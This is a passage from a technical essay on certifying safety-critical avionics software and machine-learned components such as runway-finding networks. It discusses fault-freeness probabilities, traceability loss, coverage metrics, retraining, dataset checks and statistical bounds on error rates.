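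With *P* = 0.9, a thousand clean test flights give at least a 94% chance of surviving the next 5,000. Each such stage multiplies the total by six, so seven stages take the fleet past 62 million flights. Because *P* is 0.9, the risk over the whole sequence stays below 10%. This is less than the 42% obtained by adding the seven risks of 6%, because each of those assumes the worst *q* for its own stage and no single *q* is the worst for all of them.

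Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) show in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that each stage takes less calendar time when a fleet of self-driving vehicles is growing. If the fleet stays the same size, one clean year covers the next five. If the factory delivers vehicles at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of time, so it reaches six times the first year's total after √6, or about 2.45, years. One clean year then covers about the next year and a half.

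Not everyone accepts that this is a safe way to proceed. *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, a talk given in December 2022, applies its argument to any programme that demonstrates safety by continuing to operate, and argues that "probably perfect" arguments expose road users to undue risk. People on the early flights or roads do bear the risk that the 10% case is real. Bootstrapping limits how many people are exposed at each stage, but it still relies on *P* to justify the first stage.

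A single failure also invalidates the whole argument, because it reduces *P* to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength because it matches the normal reaction when a supposedly flawless product fails, which is to take it out of service and find the fault.

### Where does *P* come from?

The mathematics is sound, so the dispute is about whether anyone can justify a high *P*. The most direct evidence would be a series of similar products from the same developer, all fault-free. By the rule in the previous section, eight such products would support a *P* of 0.9 for the ninth. But nobody can know that the eight were fault-free, only that they passed their checks and have run for a long time without trouble. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest treating such products as having a tiny probability of failure instead of none.

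Hardly anyone has collected the necessary data. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that there was little hard evidence that recommended practices work, and that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) accepts that a better process can produce better software but finds the correlation too weak to count as evidence of dependability. Companies keep their fault records private, so outsiders mostly learn about faults from incident reports.

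Rushby and colleagues proposed to fill part of this gap by asking certifiers questions such as how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of a flawed low-level requirement. They also planned to count systems that had never failed in use. Their paper offers the theory as an explanation of what certifiers already do, but certifiers do not state a *P*. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that asking them for one is a problem, because people judge probabilities well when they get quick feedback, as weather forecasters do, and software experts get very little.

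Ladkin (2005) objects more bluntly that even the best practice leaves about one fault in every few thousand lines of code, and asks how anyone could start out confident that a program almost never fails. Part of the answer is that most faults cannot cause a catastrophe. Suppose a program of 90,000 lines has 30 faults. For a 90% chance that none is catastrophic, each fault's chance of being catastrophic can be at most about 1 in 285, if these chances are independent. That is believable for a program with few, well-guarded dangerous outputs, but much less so for one in which almost any error reaches the control surfaces.

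Wrong requirements are harder to dismiss. Rushby reports that essentially all the flight-software failures he knows of came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. The definition of fault-freeness covers wrong requirements, so they lower *P*. If there is a 5% chance that a requirement is dangerously wrong, no amount of tracing and coverage can raise *P* above 0.95.

Defenders of current practice can point to its record. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, takes the large volume of safety-critical software in use as evidence that process-based methods work. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what its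 designers had specified, so the crashes fit Rushby's finding about requirements, but his 2011 statement now needs qualification.

Even before those crashes, Rushby doubted that the record supported 10⁻⁹. Software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and to several incidents, and he guessed that the failure rate of recent software might be 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. He supposed that the massive testing of whole aircraft keeps *q* below 10⁻³. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻³ gives a chance of about 10⁻⁴ that Level A software is imperfect, or *P* = 0.9999. The result is very sensitive to his guess about *q*. If faulty software typically fails once in a million hours, the same failure rate gives *P* = 0.9.

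The record also cannot show how much DO-178C contributed to it. Rushby lists other possible causes, including thorough accident investigation, experienced companies with a strong safety culture, close supervision by the aircraft makers, and designs that change slowly between generations. He worried that outsourcing was eroding some of these. The authorities differ on how far to trust development assurance alone. According to Daniels and Tudor, EASA told a meeting that it would not accept development assurance as the only protection against a common error that could cause a total loss of flight controls.

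Some safety engineers treat *P* as 1, which the theory does not permit. Ashmore describes fault trees that give software a failure rate such as 10⁻³¹. In his example, a program is paired with a mechanical part that has a failure rate of 10⁻², and each backs up the other. A third part, with a rate of 10⁻⁵, has no backup. If the program's rate is set at 10⁻³¹, the third part looks like the only one worth improving. If engineers can justify only 10⁻² for the program, the pair fails ten times as often as the third part.

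These points limit what the fault-freeness argument can do for code, though they do not refute it. Under that argument, a modest and imaginable belief that a program is fault-free would be enough, and early service can strengthen that belief. Whether the belief is true of a particular program is still a judgement, and the record supporting it is good but ambiguous.

### A component with known errors

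The judgement is much harder to make for a learned component. Developers freeze a runway-finding network knowing that it gets some of its test images wrong. If every wrong answer counts as a failure, the network is certainly not fault-free, so *P* = 0. Its chance of survival is then (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as the fleet keeps flying, and the assessor must measure *q* by testing.

Bootstrapping does not help either. With *P* = 0, the conservative calculation gives a worst-case chance of zero for failure-free operation over any future period, because the assessor can always attribute the clean record to luck. Similarly, if a network makes no errors on 10,000 test images, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 3 in 10,000, but there is no reason to think that it is zero. Bishop and colleagues do not find a zero failure probability generally plausible for the control functions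 of self-driving vehicles, which are complex and depend heavily on machine learning.

One could reasonably reply that a network should be allowed harmless errors, since code is allowed harmless faults. Placing a runway corner one pixel too far to the left is an error on the test set but does not endanger the aircraft, while placing the runway on a parallel taxiway might. *P* should therefore be the probability that no image in the operational domain makes the network give a dangerous answer, which could in principle be high even for a network with thousands of small errors.

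Seeing only harmless errors is weak evidence for this. Suppose a network gets 100 out of 100,000 test images wrong, and none of the 100 errors is dangerous. At 95% confidence, fewer than about 3% of its errors are dangerous. Multiplying this by the error rate of 1 in 1,000 gives a limit of about 3 dangerous errors per 100,000 images. Testing 100,000 images without a dangerous error gives the same limit even if there are no harmless errors, so the harmless errors add no evidence. For a network that processes ten images per second and must make fewer than 10⁻⁹ dangerous errors per flight hour, the limit is about a billion times too high.

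Reviewers can give a reason why a fault in code cannot do worse than it has done so far, because they can read the faulty line and follow its effects. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, hold that very high confidence in a critical component requires a thorough understanding of its internal design. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), they argue from the same perspective that nobody can assure the accuracy of the world model that machine-learned perception builds. A developer who wanted to claim *P* = 0.9 for dangerous faults would need some substitute for understanding the network's internal design, or a long series of similar networks with clean records over whole fleet lifetimes.

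Bishop and colleagues consider a weaker claim, "effective fault-freeness", meaning that the failure probability is below some tiny value but not necessarily zero. They show that this works as well as true fault-freeness for a short period. In their example, a developer is 80% confident that a vehicle has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. At that rate, the chance of an accident in the first million kilometres is only 1%, which is small enough to ignore. For an aircraft type that will fly 100 million hours, keeping the chance of failure to 1% requires a failure rate below 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The developer would have to justify believing in a rate ten times lower than the one that testing could not show.

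A claim that software is effectively fault-free is also more fragile than a claim that it is truly fault-free when test cases may resemble one another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that if an assessor doubts that the tests are independent, a very long run without failures can reduce confidence. Even a very good system should eventually fail, so a long enough run of successes suggests that the tests are too similar. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that this cannot happen if the system may be truly fault-free, because a fault-free system would pass every test whether or not the tests were independent.

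Researchers have nevertheless taken this route for learned components, with much less demanding targets. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) starts from confidence in a small failure probability, such as 10⁻⁴ per demand, and adds evidence from failure-free operation. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) carries evidence from one operational domain to another for a self-driving vehicle. In its example, the target is one failure in 1,000 scenarios and the initial confidence is 80%. 200 failure-free scenarios in the new domain raise confidence to 84.4%, and a further 1,000 from the old domain raise it to 89.9%. The method is useful at that scale, but the initial 80% confidence still needs separate justification.

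Bertolino and Strigini considered a *P* above 0.9 plausible in two situations. In one, the program is extremely simple, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, and people have checked it very thoroughly. In the other, the claim covers only particular kinds of failure, and a formal proof rules them out. A network that finds runways is not simple, so its developer would need a proof that covers every dangerous answer. The developer could instead claim that a simple conventional monitor that blocks the network's dangerous answers is fault-free. Bishop and colleagues think a monitor could have a high *P* for a vehicle in a closed, predictable place such as a mine, but they would not claim this for a car in ordinary traffic, where dangerous situations can be too complex for a simple check to detect.

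## What is lost when behaviour comes from data?

Reviewers can justify their trust in the landing-gear horn because they have read a requirement that covers every case, a line of code that implements it, and tests that would expose most mistakes in that line. A developer can take a runway-finding network through the same steps, and the program that does the network's arithmetic will pass. But reviewers will learn very little from these steps about the weights, which determine what the network does.

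The aviation industry has known about this mismatch for some years. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), from the standards body SAE International, assesses whether current aerospace standards are compatible with the usual way of developing machine learning, and outlines what a new standard would need. *AFE 87* (2020), a similar report from the research cooperative AVSI, concludes that learned components remove the basis on which engineers currently assure individual pieces of software. Its project members came from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, among others.

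### A specification partly hidden in the data

The horn's requirement refers to a gear position, a height and a flap setting, which all have definite values, whereas "detect the runway" refers to something nobody can define in pixels. The same asphalt is pale at noon, nearly black after rain and a pattern of lights at night. Engineers can specify how accurately the network must place the runway's corners, and in what conditions, but not which patterns of brightness make up a runway. If they could, they would program that rule and would not need a network. AVSI makes the same point about road vehicles by asking what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be.

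The labelled training images supply the missing part. *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, by Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues, summarises AVSI's finding that the data "(invisibly)" contain the requirements. Reviewers therefore cannot tell what else the examples have specified. The paper cites image classifiers that recognised horses by a watermark on the photographs and boats by the water around them. If a white terminal stood beside the runway in most of the training images, a runway-finding network might learn to rely on the terminal, although nobody wrote or approved that requirement.

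In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) says engineers may find it difficult to describe a learned component's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from the system to its parts. It adds that they cannot separate that behaviour from the data and the learning process. AVSI finds that a training set is "not an adequate substitute for a specification", because it may be incomplete and is not guaranteed to represent the possible inputs. A reviewer can look up in the requirement what the horn should do at 801 feet, but a dataset contains answers only for its own examples.

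### Weights without reasons

Someone who reads the horn's code can ask which requirement any line serves. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a gap analysis from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, considers the traceability objectives irrelevant to learned components. No layer, neuron (the unit within a layer that computes one weighted total) or weight represents a design choice that an engineer could trace to a particular requirement. Each weight's final value reflects all the training images together.

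*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that a network's real source code is the training process and the weights, and that the requirements document specifies neither. It also objects that some models can give different answers to the same input. This is true of language models that generate text partly at random. The frozen, deterministic models that aircraft makers propose to use are repeatable, but they still cannot be traced to the requirements.

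Losing the ability to trace backwards, from implementation to requirements, is worse than losing the ability to trace forwards. When engineers find a line of code that mutes the horn but no requirement for it, they know to investigate. AVSI points out that engineers may be unable to trace a network back to its requirements at all, so they cannot use traceability to show that it has no unintended function.

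Developers sometimes prune a network by removing the weights and neurons that contribute least to its outputs. This often removes more than 90% of the network with little effect on performance. AVSI compares pruning to removing dead code, but engineers remove dead code because no requirement calls for it, whereas they prune a weight because it has little effect on the network's answers to the images they have. Pruning would therefore keep a weight that responds to the white terminal, since it affects many of those answers, but might remove one that matters only in rare weather.

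Code review also becomes less effective. A reviewer can confirm that the program multiplies and adds correctly, but the same program would run a good runway-finding network, a bad one, or one of the same shape trained to find something else. Reading the weights does not help, because millions of numbers do not describe any intended behaviour. Reviewers can inspect the training images instead, but AVSI warns that networks can react to differences people do not perceive, which may compromise human review.

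### Images that look the same

The horn's testers tried heights just above and just below 800 feet. They did not try every height above that, because the requirement is the same for all of them. Testers call such a group of inputs an equivalence class, and test only one or two members, assuming the rest will behave the same way. Even for code this is an assumption, as Jackson's warning about similar inputs implies. A program could mishandle 3,127 feet and no other height. But the code would then have to contain something that singles out 3,127 feet, and a reviewer could look for it. A reviewer cannot check a neural network this way, because nobody can tell from its weights where its treatment of images changes.

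Adversarial examples show how close to a correctly handled image such a change can be. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets it wrong. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, describe two common ways to make them. One of these, projected gradient descent, looks for a change δ to the image that solves

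maximise *L*(*h*(*x* + δ), *y*), with no pixel changed by more than ε

Here *x* is the original image, *y* is the right answer, *h* is the network and *L* measures its error. The method calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the error, shifts each pixel a little in that direction, and repeats.

Small changes are enough because they add up. Suppose a neuron takes in 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Raising each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01 shifts the neuron's weighted sum by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the changes are the same size but in random directions, they mostly cancel out, and the typical shift is about 0.01. A tester who added random noise to the image would therefore see about a hundredth of the effect and might conclude that the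 network was stable.

Few people could alter the pixels in an aircraft's camera, and the weather is unlikely to alter them in the same way. Adversarial examples are therefore poor evidence that a network will fail often. But they do show that a correct answer on one image does not guarantee a correct answer on another that looks identical, so a tester cannot use one image to represent a class. The changes can also be physical and visible. Schweiger and colleagues mention special symbols that caused a network to misread road signs. They conclude that, for object recognition, nobody can ever test the possible inputs completely or restrict them in a meaningful way.

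### Two tests that cover all the code

Coverage measurement is supposed to warn engineers when their tests have missed something. To see what happens to this safeguard, suppose a developer trains a tiny network to operate the horn. It has three inputs, which are 1 for yes and 0 for no, and two neurons. Each neuron calculates a total and passes it on if it is positive, and otherwise passes on zero. The horn sounds if the sum of the two results is above zero. Suppose training produces these totals:

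first neuron: gear + low − flaps − 1

second neuron: gear − low + flaps − 1

The table gives the results of the four tests that achieved MC/DC on the hand-written horn code, then the case where the aircraft is low with landing flaps set and its wheels up.

| Test | Gear not locked down | Below 800 feet | Landing flaps set | First neuron | Second neuron | Horn | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
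| 1 | yes | yes | no | 1 | 0 | sounds | sounds |
| 2 | no | yes | no | 0 | 0 | silent | silent |
| 3 | yes | no | no | 0 | 0 | silent | silent |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | 0 | 1 | sounds | sounds |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | 0 | 0 | silent | sounds |

The program decides only whether each neuron's total is positive and whether the final sum is above zero. In test 1, the first neuron's total is positive and the second's is not, so this test covers both outcomes of the neuron decision. Tests 1 and 2 together cover both outcomes of the final decision. Each decision has a single condition, so these two tests achieve full MC/DC. The hand-written horn needed four tests because its three conditions appeared in the code. In the network, those conditions are encoded as numbers, which a coverage tool does not examine.

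The network passes all four original tests and fails the fifth. It has learned the same "exclusive or" as the programmer's faulty code. If the first neuron did not depend on the flaps, the network would be correct in all eight cases, but its program would be unchanged and the same two tests would cover it.

Real networks behave in much the same way. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports that ten randomly chosen inputs executed all of the code in each of 15 networks, which were built for tasks such as steering a car, recognising objects and detecting malware. Cofer therefore rejects structural coverage for networks, arguing that 100% is too easy to reach and that the result cannot reveal unintended behaviour or gaps in the data.

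### Counting neurons instead of lines

DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage. It measures the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as the counterpart of statement coverage. Neuron coverage is harder to achieve than code coverage. The ten inputs that executed all the code activated at most 33% of the neurons in any network tested, and only 0.3% in one that recognises objects.

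DeepXplore is also a tool for generating tests. It takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an image until they disagree, while trying to activate as many neurons as it can. When two networks disagree, at least one is usually wrong, so the tool can find errors without anyone supplying the right answer, and it found thousands. It also reached 100% neuron coverage quickly, once its developers had excluded the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate. For the steering networks, this took about 12 seconds, starting from 12 images. A 12-second search is not thorough testing of a component that steers, even if it activates every neuron counted.

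The coverage figure also depends heavily on the threshold, and no requirement determines which threshold is right. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured eight networks on unaltered images and found average coverage of 86% with a threshold of 0 and 1.2% with a threshold of 0.75.

Later measures capture the behaviour of neurons in more detail. One divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Youcheng Sun and colleagues developed another group of measures by adapting MC/DC. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes one of these, sign-sign coverage, which considers pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. Tests cover a pair if they show that a change of sign in the first neuron can by itself change the sign of the second. *An Overview of Structural Coverage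 Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that calculates these measures and applies it to networks including TaxiNet, which was designed for taxiing aircraft.

The faulty horn network also satisfies these criteria. Tests 1 and 4 together activate both neurons, which gives full neuron coverage. Only the first neuron switches between positive and zero from test 1 to test 3, and only the second does from test 3 to test 4. The horn changes both times, so these three tests satisfy the MC/DC-like criterion, yet they miss the mistake. In hand-written code, a condition such as "below 800 feet" comes from the requirement, so a test that shows its effect checks required behaviour. The same kind of test on a neuron shows that the neuron affects the horn, but not whether it should.

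### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Neuron coverage could still be worth measuring if test sets with higher coverage found more faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this on eight networks, four for handwritten digits, two for small photographs and two for steering a car. They took two standard methods of making adversarial examples and added a term that rewards spreading activity across more neurons. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. For each network, method and threshold, they calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images that fooled the network.

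Of the 64 correlations, only two were strongly positive, and both came from the same small digit network under the same method. Thirty-three were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with 44 of 64 correlations negative. As the strength of the extra term rose from zero to its maximum, the average share of images that fooled the network fell from 65% to 35%. Part of that fall is expected, because a method with two goals will do less well on the first. Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation and do not call neuron coverage useless, but they advise against making it the goal of test generation.

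In three experiments, DeepXplore found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements when it tried to increase coverage than when it did not, though the inputs it found were more varied. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults reported in earlier work probably came from searching for adversarial examples rather than from high coverage. It found adversarial examples throughout the space that the coverage criteria divide up. Another 2019 paper reached the conclusion in its title, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*.

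Research on coverage has nevertheless continued. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers and still lists how structural coverage relates to the aims of testing as an open problem. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines NLC, a leading measure from 2023 that calculates how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. The paper finds that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, and two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. NLC's designers avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use 100% coverage as a stopping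 point.

The newest study, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested coverage on language models and found that inputs that cause errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs that merely contain noise. Coverage was better at measuring variety. It correctly reflected how varied the inputs were in 26 of 33 configurations, and how evenly they were spread over categories in 30. Language models are very different from a network that finds runways, but the earlier results on images show the same pattern, in which coverage rises when inputs are new to the network, whether or not the network gets them wrong.

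Kim and colleagues object that nearly all these studies count only adversarial examples as faults, and so cannot show whether coverage helps to find ordinary failures, such as a runway missed in low sun. As a small first test of other faults, they seeded 101 networks with typical developers' mistakes. The original test images exposed 44 of them, and slightly altered images, of a kind that NLC had rated lower, exposed 46, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion.

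The correlation studies may also set too high a standard for neuron coverage, since Harel-Canada and colleagues cite evidence that code coverage does not reliably track fault detection either. Code coverage is useful mainly because engineers can compare an unexecuted line with the requirements. When a tool reports that neuron 4,017 never became active, they have no requirement to compare it with, so they cannot tell whether it is a problem.

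### Repairing one answer can change others

Suppose flight tests reveal the horn's mistake. In the hand-written version, a programmer replaces the "exclusive or" with an "or". Engineers can follow the links from that line to the requirement and tests that the change affects, and trace the flow of data to see which other lines depend on it. Patches sometimes introduce new faults, which is why Littlewood would restart the count of failure-free hours. But reviews of unrelated code remain valid, and engineers can make a case for which code is unrelated.

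The network has no such boundary. Changing the constant in the first neuron from −1 to −0.5 raises the neuron's total in test 5 from 0 to 0.5, so the horn sounds as required. But the horn now also sounds in test 2, when the aircraft is low with its wheels safely down, and in test 3, when it is high with its wheels up and its flaps not set for landing. The network had passed both tests before the change. Removing the flaps from the first neuron's total is a better repair, and a person can find it by studying two neurons and eight cases. In a large network, training makes the changes, and it usually alters many weights that also affect the network's answers on images nobody was trying to fix.

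Retraining often improves average performance. DeepXplore reports that adding 100 error-causing images to the training data of three digit-recognition networks raised accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than adding images chosen by other methods. But a better average can hide new errors. If a runway-finding network makes 100 errors on 100,000 test images before retraining and 80 after, it may have corrected 20 answers and changed no others, or it may have corrected all 100 and introduced 80 new errors, some of them perhaps more dangerous than the old ones.

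Developers can easily rerun the test images on the new network and compare its answers with the old ones, but this shows only how the answers have changed on those images. Evidence from flights is harder to carry over. Developers can replay recorded images to the new network, but if its answers differ from the old ones, the aircraft would have flown a different path and its camera would have seen different images. AVSI tells developers to find out how training on new data affects earlier performance and robustness and, like the FAA, wants every updated model to be assured again. EASA's 2026 paper lists model updates among the changes to which these systems may be sensitive.

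### What dataset checks restore

Some of the link between the requirements and the aircraft remains. Engineers can write requirements for the data, such as that the training images must include wet runways at dusk, and then check the dataset against them. AVSI proposes checking for wrong formats, missing or inconsistent values and dependencies between inputs, and checking whether the data represent the intended use. It also wants a record that links each dataset to the requirements. EASA's 2026 paper suggests that authorities ask how an applicant selected, labelled and protected the data.

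These checks can partly serve the purpose that coverage serves for code. Suppose engineers list six factors, such as weather, time of day and runway surface, with five values each. That makes 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and a computer can count the images in each one. A combination with no images is a gap that someone can investigate, like an unexecuted line of code. Cofer suggests measuring completeness this way, by scenarios instead of pixels. But the count covers only the factors that someone thought to list. The horse photographs could have passed a check for breed, pose and lighting, because "has a watermark" would not have been on the list.

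After training, engineers can use conventional methods to show that the program installed on the aircraft gives the same answers as the trained model. Cofer's diagram of the development process shows the steps before and after training as mostly unchanged, with a gap between them.

| Link | Hand-written code | Learned component |
|---|---|---|
| From the system's requirements to something detailed enough to build from | Engineers write and review detailed requirements | Engineers write data requirements and check the dataset against them |
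| From there to behaviour | Reviewers compare each line with its requirement | Training sets the weights, and no reviewer can follow the step |
| From behaviour to the installed program | Engineers test the program on the aircraft's computer | Engineers compare the installed program's answers with the trained model's |
| From behaviour back to the requirements | Engineers investigate any code that no requirement explains | Nothing comparable |

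Dataset checks therefore partly restore the first link, and conventional engineering preserves the third. The checks are worth doing because poor data will produce a poor network. But a network can learn the wrong rule from a dataset that passes every check, so the checks are evidence about the data, and only indirectly about what the network does.

The gap is much narrower for simple components. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) applied EASA's proposed process for learned components to a small network that uses voltages measured at different currents to identify which coloured light is connected to an aircraft's computer. Their hazard analysis found that mistaking another device for a light could start a fire. They met key objectives of the process, but still concluded that existing standards do not apply directly to machine learning, partly because data specify the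 behaviour and partly because engineers can verify so little of the network's internal workings.

Cofer also expects networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs to be usable even at Level A, if developers can justify the absence of unintended behaviour with mathematics or extremely dense test data. Three sensor readings, each rounded to one of 1,000 values, have a billion combinations, and a computer that checks a million per second can check them all in 17 minutes. A small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. To check every combination, engineers also need to know the right answer for each one. They already have these answers for many simple components because, as Cofer notes, a conventional method exists and the network only saves memory or computing time. They had no such method for finding a runway in a camera image,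 which is why they turned to a network.

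## What can a test set show about a learned component?

Nobody can test a network on every possible runway image or verify it by reading its weights, so developers run it on a sample of images, called a test set, and count its errors. If every test image is an independent random draw from the operational domain, developers can use this count to estimate an upper bound on how often the network will be wrong on new images.

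### From images to flight hours

The calculation for test images is the same as for failure-free hours. If a component makes no errors on 3 million images, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in a million.

If a network gets 100 of 100,000 test images wrong, its true error rate is below 118 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. Test sets can measure error rates of around one in a thousand accurately and affordably.

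Aviation needs far lower error rates because a camera takes so many images. At ten images per second, 3 million images amount to 83 hours of flying, and an error rate of one in a million means an error about every 28 hours. If any error counted as a catastrophic failure, the network could make no more than one error in 36 trillion images, the figure given earlier. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 10¹⁴ images without an error.

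*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a landing system that the Swiss company Daedalean developed and flew on a small Cessna in a joint project with the FAA. The system's camera takes six images per second. One network finds the runway, and a second measures its outline so that ordinary software can calculate the aircraft's position. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that 20 professional annotators would need about six weeks to label them. At that pace, the same 20 people would need about 12 million years to label 10¹⁴ images.

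### What filtering over time changes

An error on a single image seldom matters, because landing systems combine many images. Daedalean's tracker accepts a runway only after several detections in a row, and drops it only after several misses in a row. A Kalman filter then combines each new estimate of the aircraft's position with a prediction based on how the aircraft moves, and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain.

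Balduzzi and colleagues work through a case in which the network misses the runway in one image out of ten. Over five minutes, or 1,800 images, a tracker that gives up after five misses in a row has a 1.6% chance of losing the runway. If it waits for ten misses, the chance is

1,800 × 0.9 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁷

The 0.9 is the chance that the network got the image before the run right, which ensures that each run counts once.

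Applying the same reasoning to the catastrophic limit greatly changes the required test set. The table assumes ten images per second and a failure only when a given number of images in a row are wrong.

| Wrong images in a row that cause a failure | Error rate allowed per image | Error-free test images needed at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 36 trillion | 108 trillion |
| 3 | 1 in 33,000 | 99,000 |
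| 5 | 1 in 510 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 1 in 23 | 70 |

Seventy images cannot show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. The table gives this result because its calculation treats each error as independent of the one before, but successive images show almost the same scene. Balduzzi and colleagues found that errors in their second network's measurements remained correlated for about three seconds, or 18 images from their camera. They nevertheless assume independent errors in their calculations for the tracker and the Kalman filter, and say that a complete analysis should include the correlation.

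A system that tolerates isolated errors can still fail often if the errors are correlated. Suppose a network gets one image in 1,000 wrong, and after a wrong image the next one is also wrong nine times out of ten. At ten images per second, it gets an average of 36 images wrong per hour, in 3.6 bursts that average ten images each. About 39% of the bursts last for at least ten images, so a system that fails after ten wrong images in a row would fail about 1.4 times per hour. With the same error rate and independent errors, it would fail about once in 10²⁵ hours.

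Some errors also last as long as the camera sees the same object. While the test aircraft was cruising between airports, Daedalean's system briefly tracked a river whose two bridges looked like the ends of a runway. Waiting for more images does not help, because they all contain the river. Balduzzi and colleagues say the false detections in their flight tests were of this kind, not random detections that happened to line up.

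Filtering still helps because it removes isolated errors and smooths the aircraft's estimated position. But its designers have to know how often long runs of errors occur, and a collection of separate images does not show this. Measuring it directly requires continuous recordings, and it would take three billion hours of them to show that dangerous runs occur less than once in a billion hours.

### Guarantees from the training data

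Learning theory offers another way to limit a network's errors on new images, by starting from its errors on the training images. The result is a generalisation bound. The simplest kind applies when training chooses among *M* possible networks:

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(ln *M* + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*)]

Here *n* is the number of independent training images and δ is the accepted chance that they are misleading. The bound grows with *M* because a larger set of networks is more likely to contain one that fits the training images by luck.

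A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can take 2³²·⁰⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰ forms, so ln *M* is about 22 million. With a million training images, the square root is 3.3, so the bound guarantees only that the true error rate is at most 330 percentage points above the training error rate. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, this guarantee is empty, or "vacuous" as researchers call it. Guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point would take about 110 billion images.

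Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) bounds measure a network's flexibility differently, by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples for which networks of a given shape could reproduce every possible set of labels. Balduzzi and colleagues report that these bounds are usually vacuous for deep networks too, because the networks are so flexible. Yet these networks often do well on new images, so the problem is with the bounds and not necessarily with the networks.

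PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", take account of what training actually did. Before looking at the data, the developer chooses a probability distribution *P* over the possible weights. Training leads to a second distribution, *Q*. One common form of the bound is

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(2√*n*/δ)) / (2*n*)]

KL(*Q*‖*P*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the distribution. If this divergence is 100,000 and the training set has a million images, the bound on the gap is 22 percentage points, which is far better than 330. Both error rates are averages over networks with weights drawn at random from *Q*, so a developer needs a further argument to apply the bound to one frozen model.

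Balduzzi and colleagues cite a 2019 bound for a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The bound guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5%, while the network's measured accuracy was 65%. EASA's MLEAP research project tried several bounds on aviation networks and found them precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, *MLEAP*, 2024). *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, describes almost all of the available techniques as narrowly applicable, hard to scale or too conservative.

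Better mathematics might tighten these bounds, but with a million examples it cannot bring them near 10⁻¹⁴ per image, because a network that errs on one image in ten million will probably show no error in a million. Balduzzi and colleagues recommend using a large set of separate images to put an upper limit on the error rate, and bounds based on the training process to check for overfitting or an unnecessarily complex network.

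### Measured errors and dangerous ones

Balduzzi and colleagues calculated what a test set of a million images would guarantee about their own system. The second network describes the runway with six numbers, such as its vanishing point and the angle between its sides, and estimates the uncertainty of each. When they divided each error by its estimated uncertainty, the average error ranged from −0.11 to 0.28 across the six numbers. With a million test images, each average would be accurate to within about 0.03.

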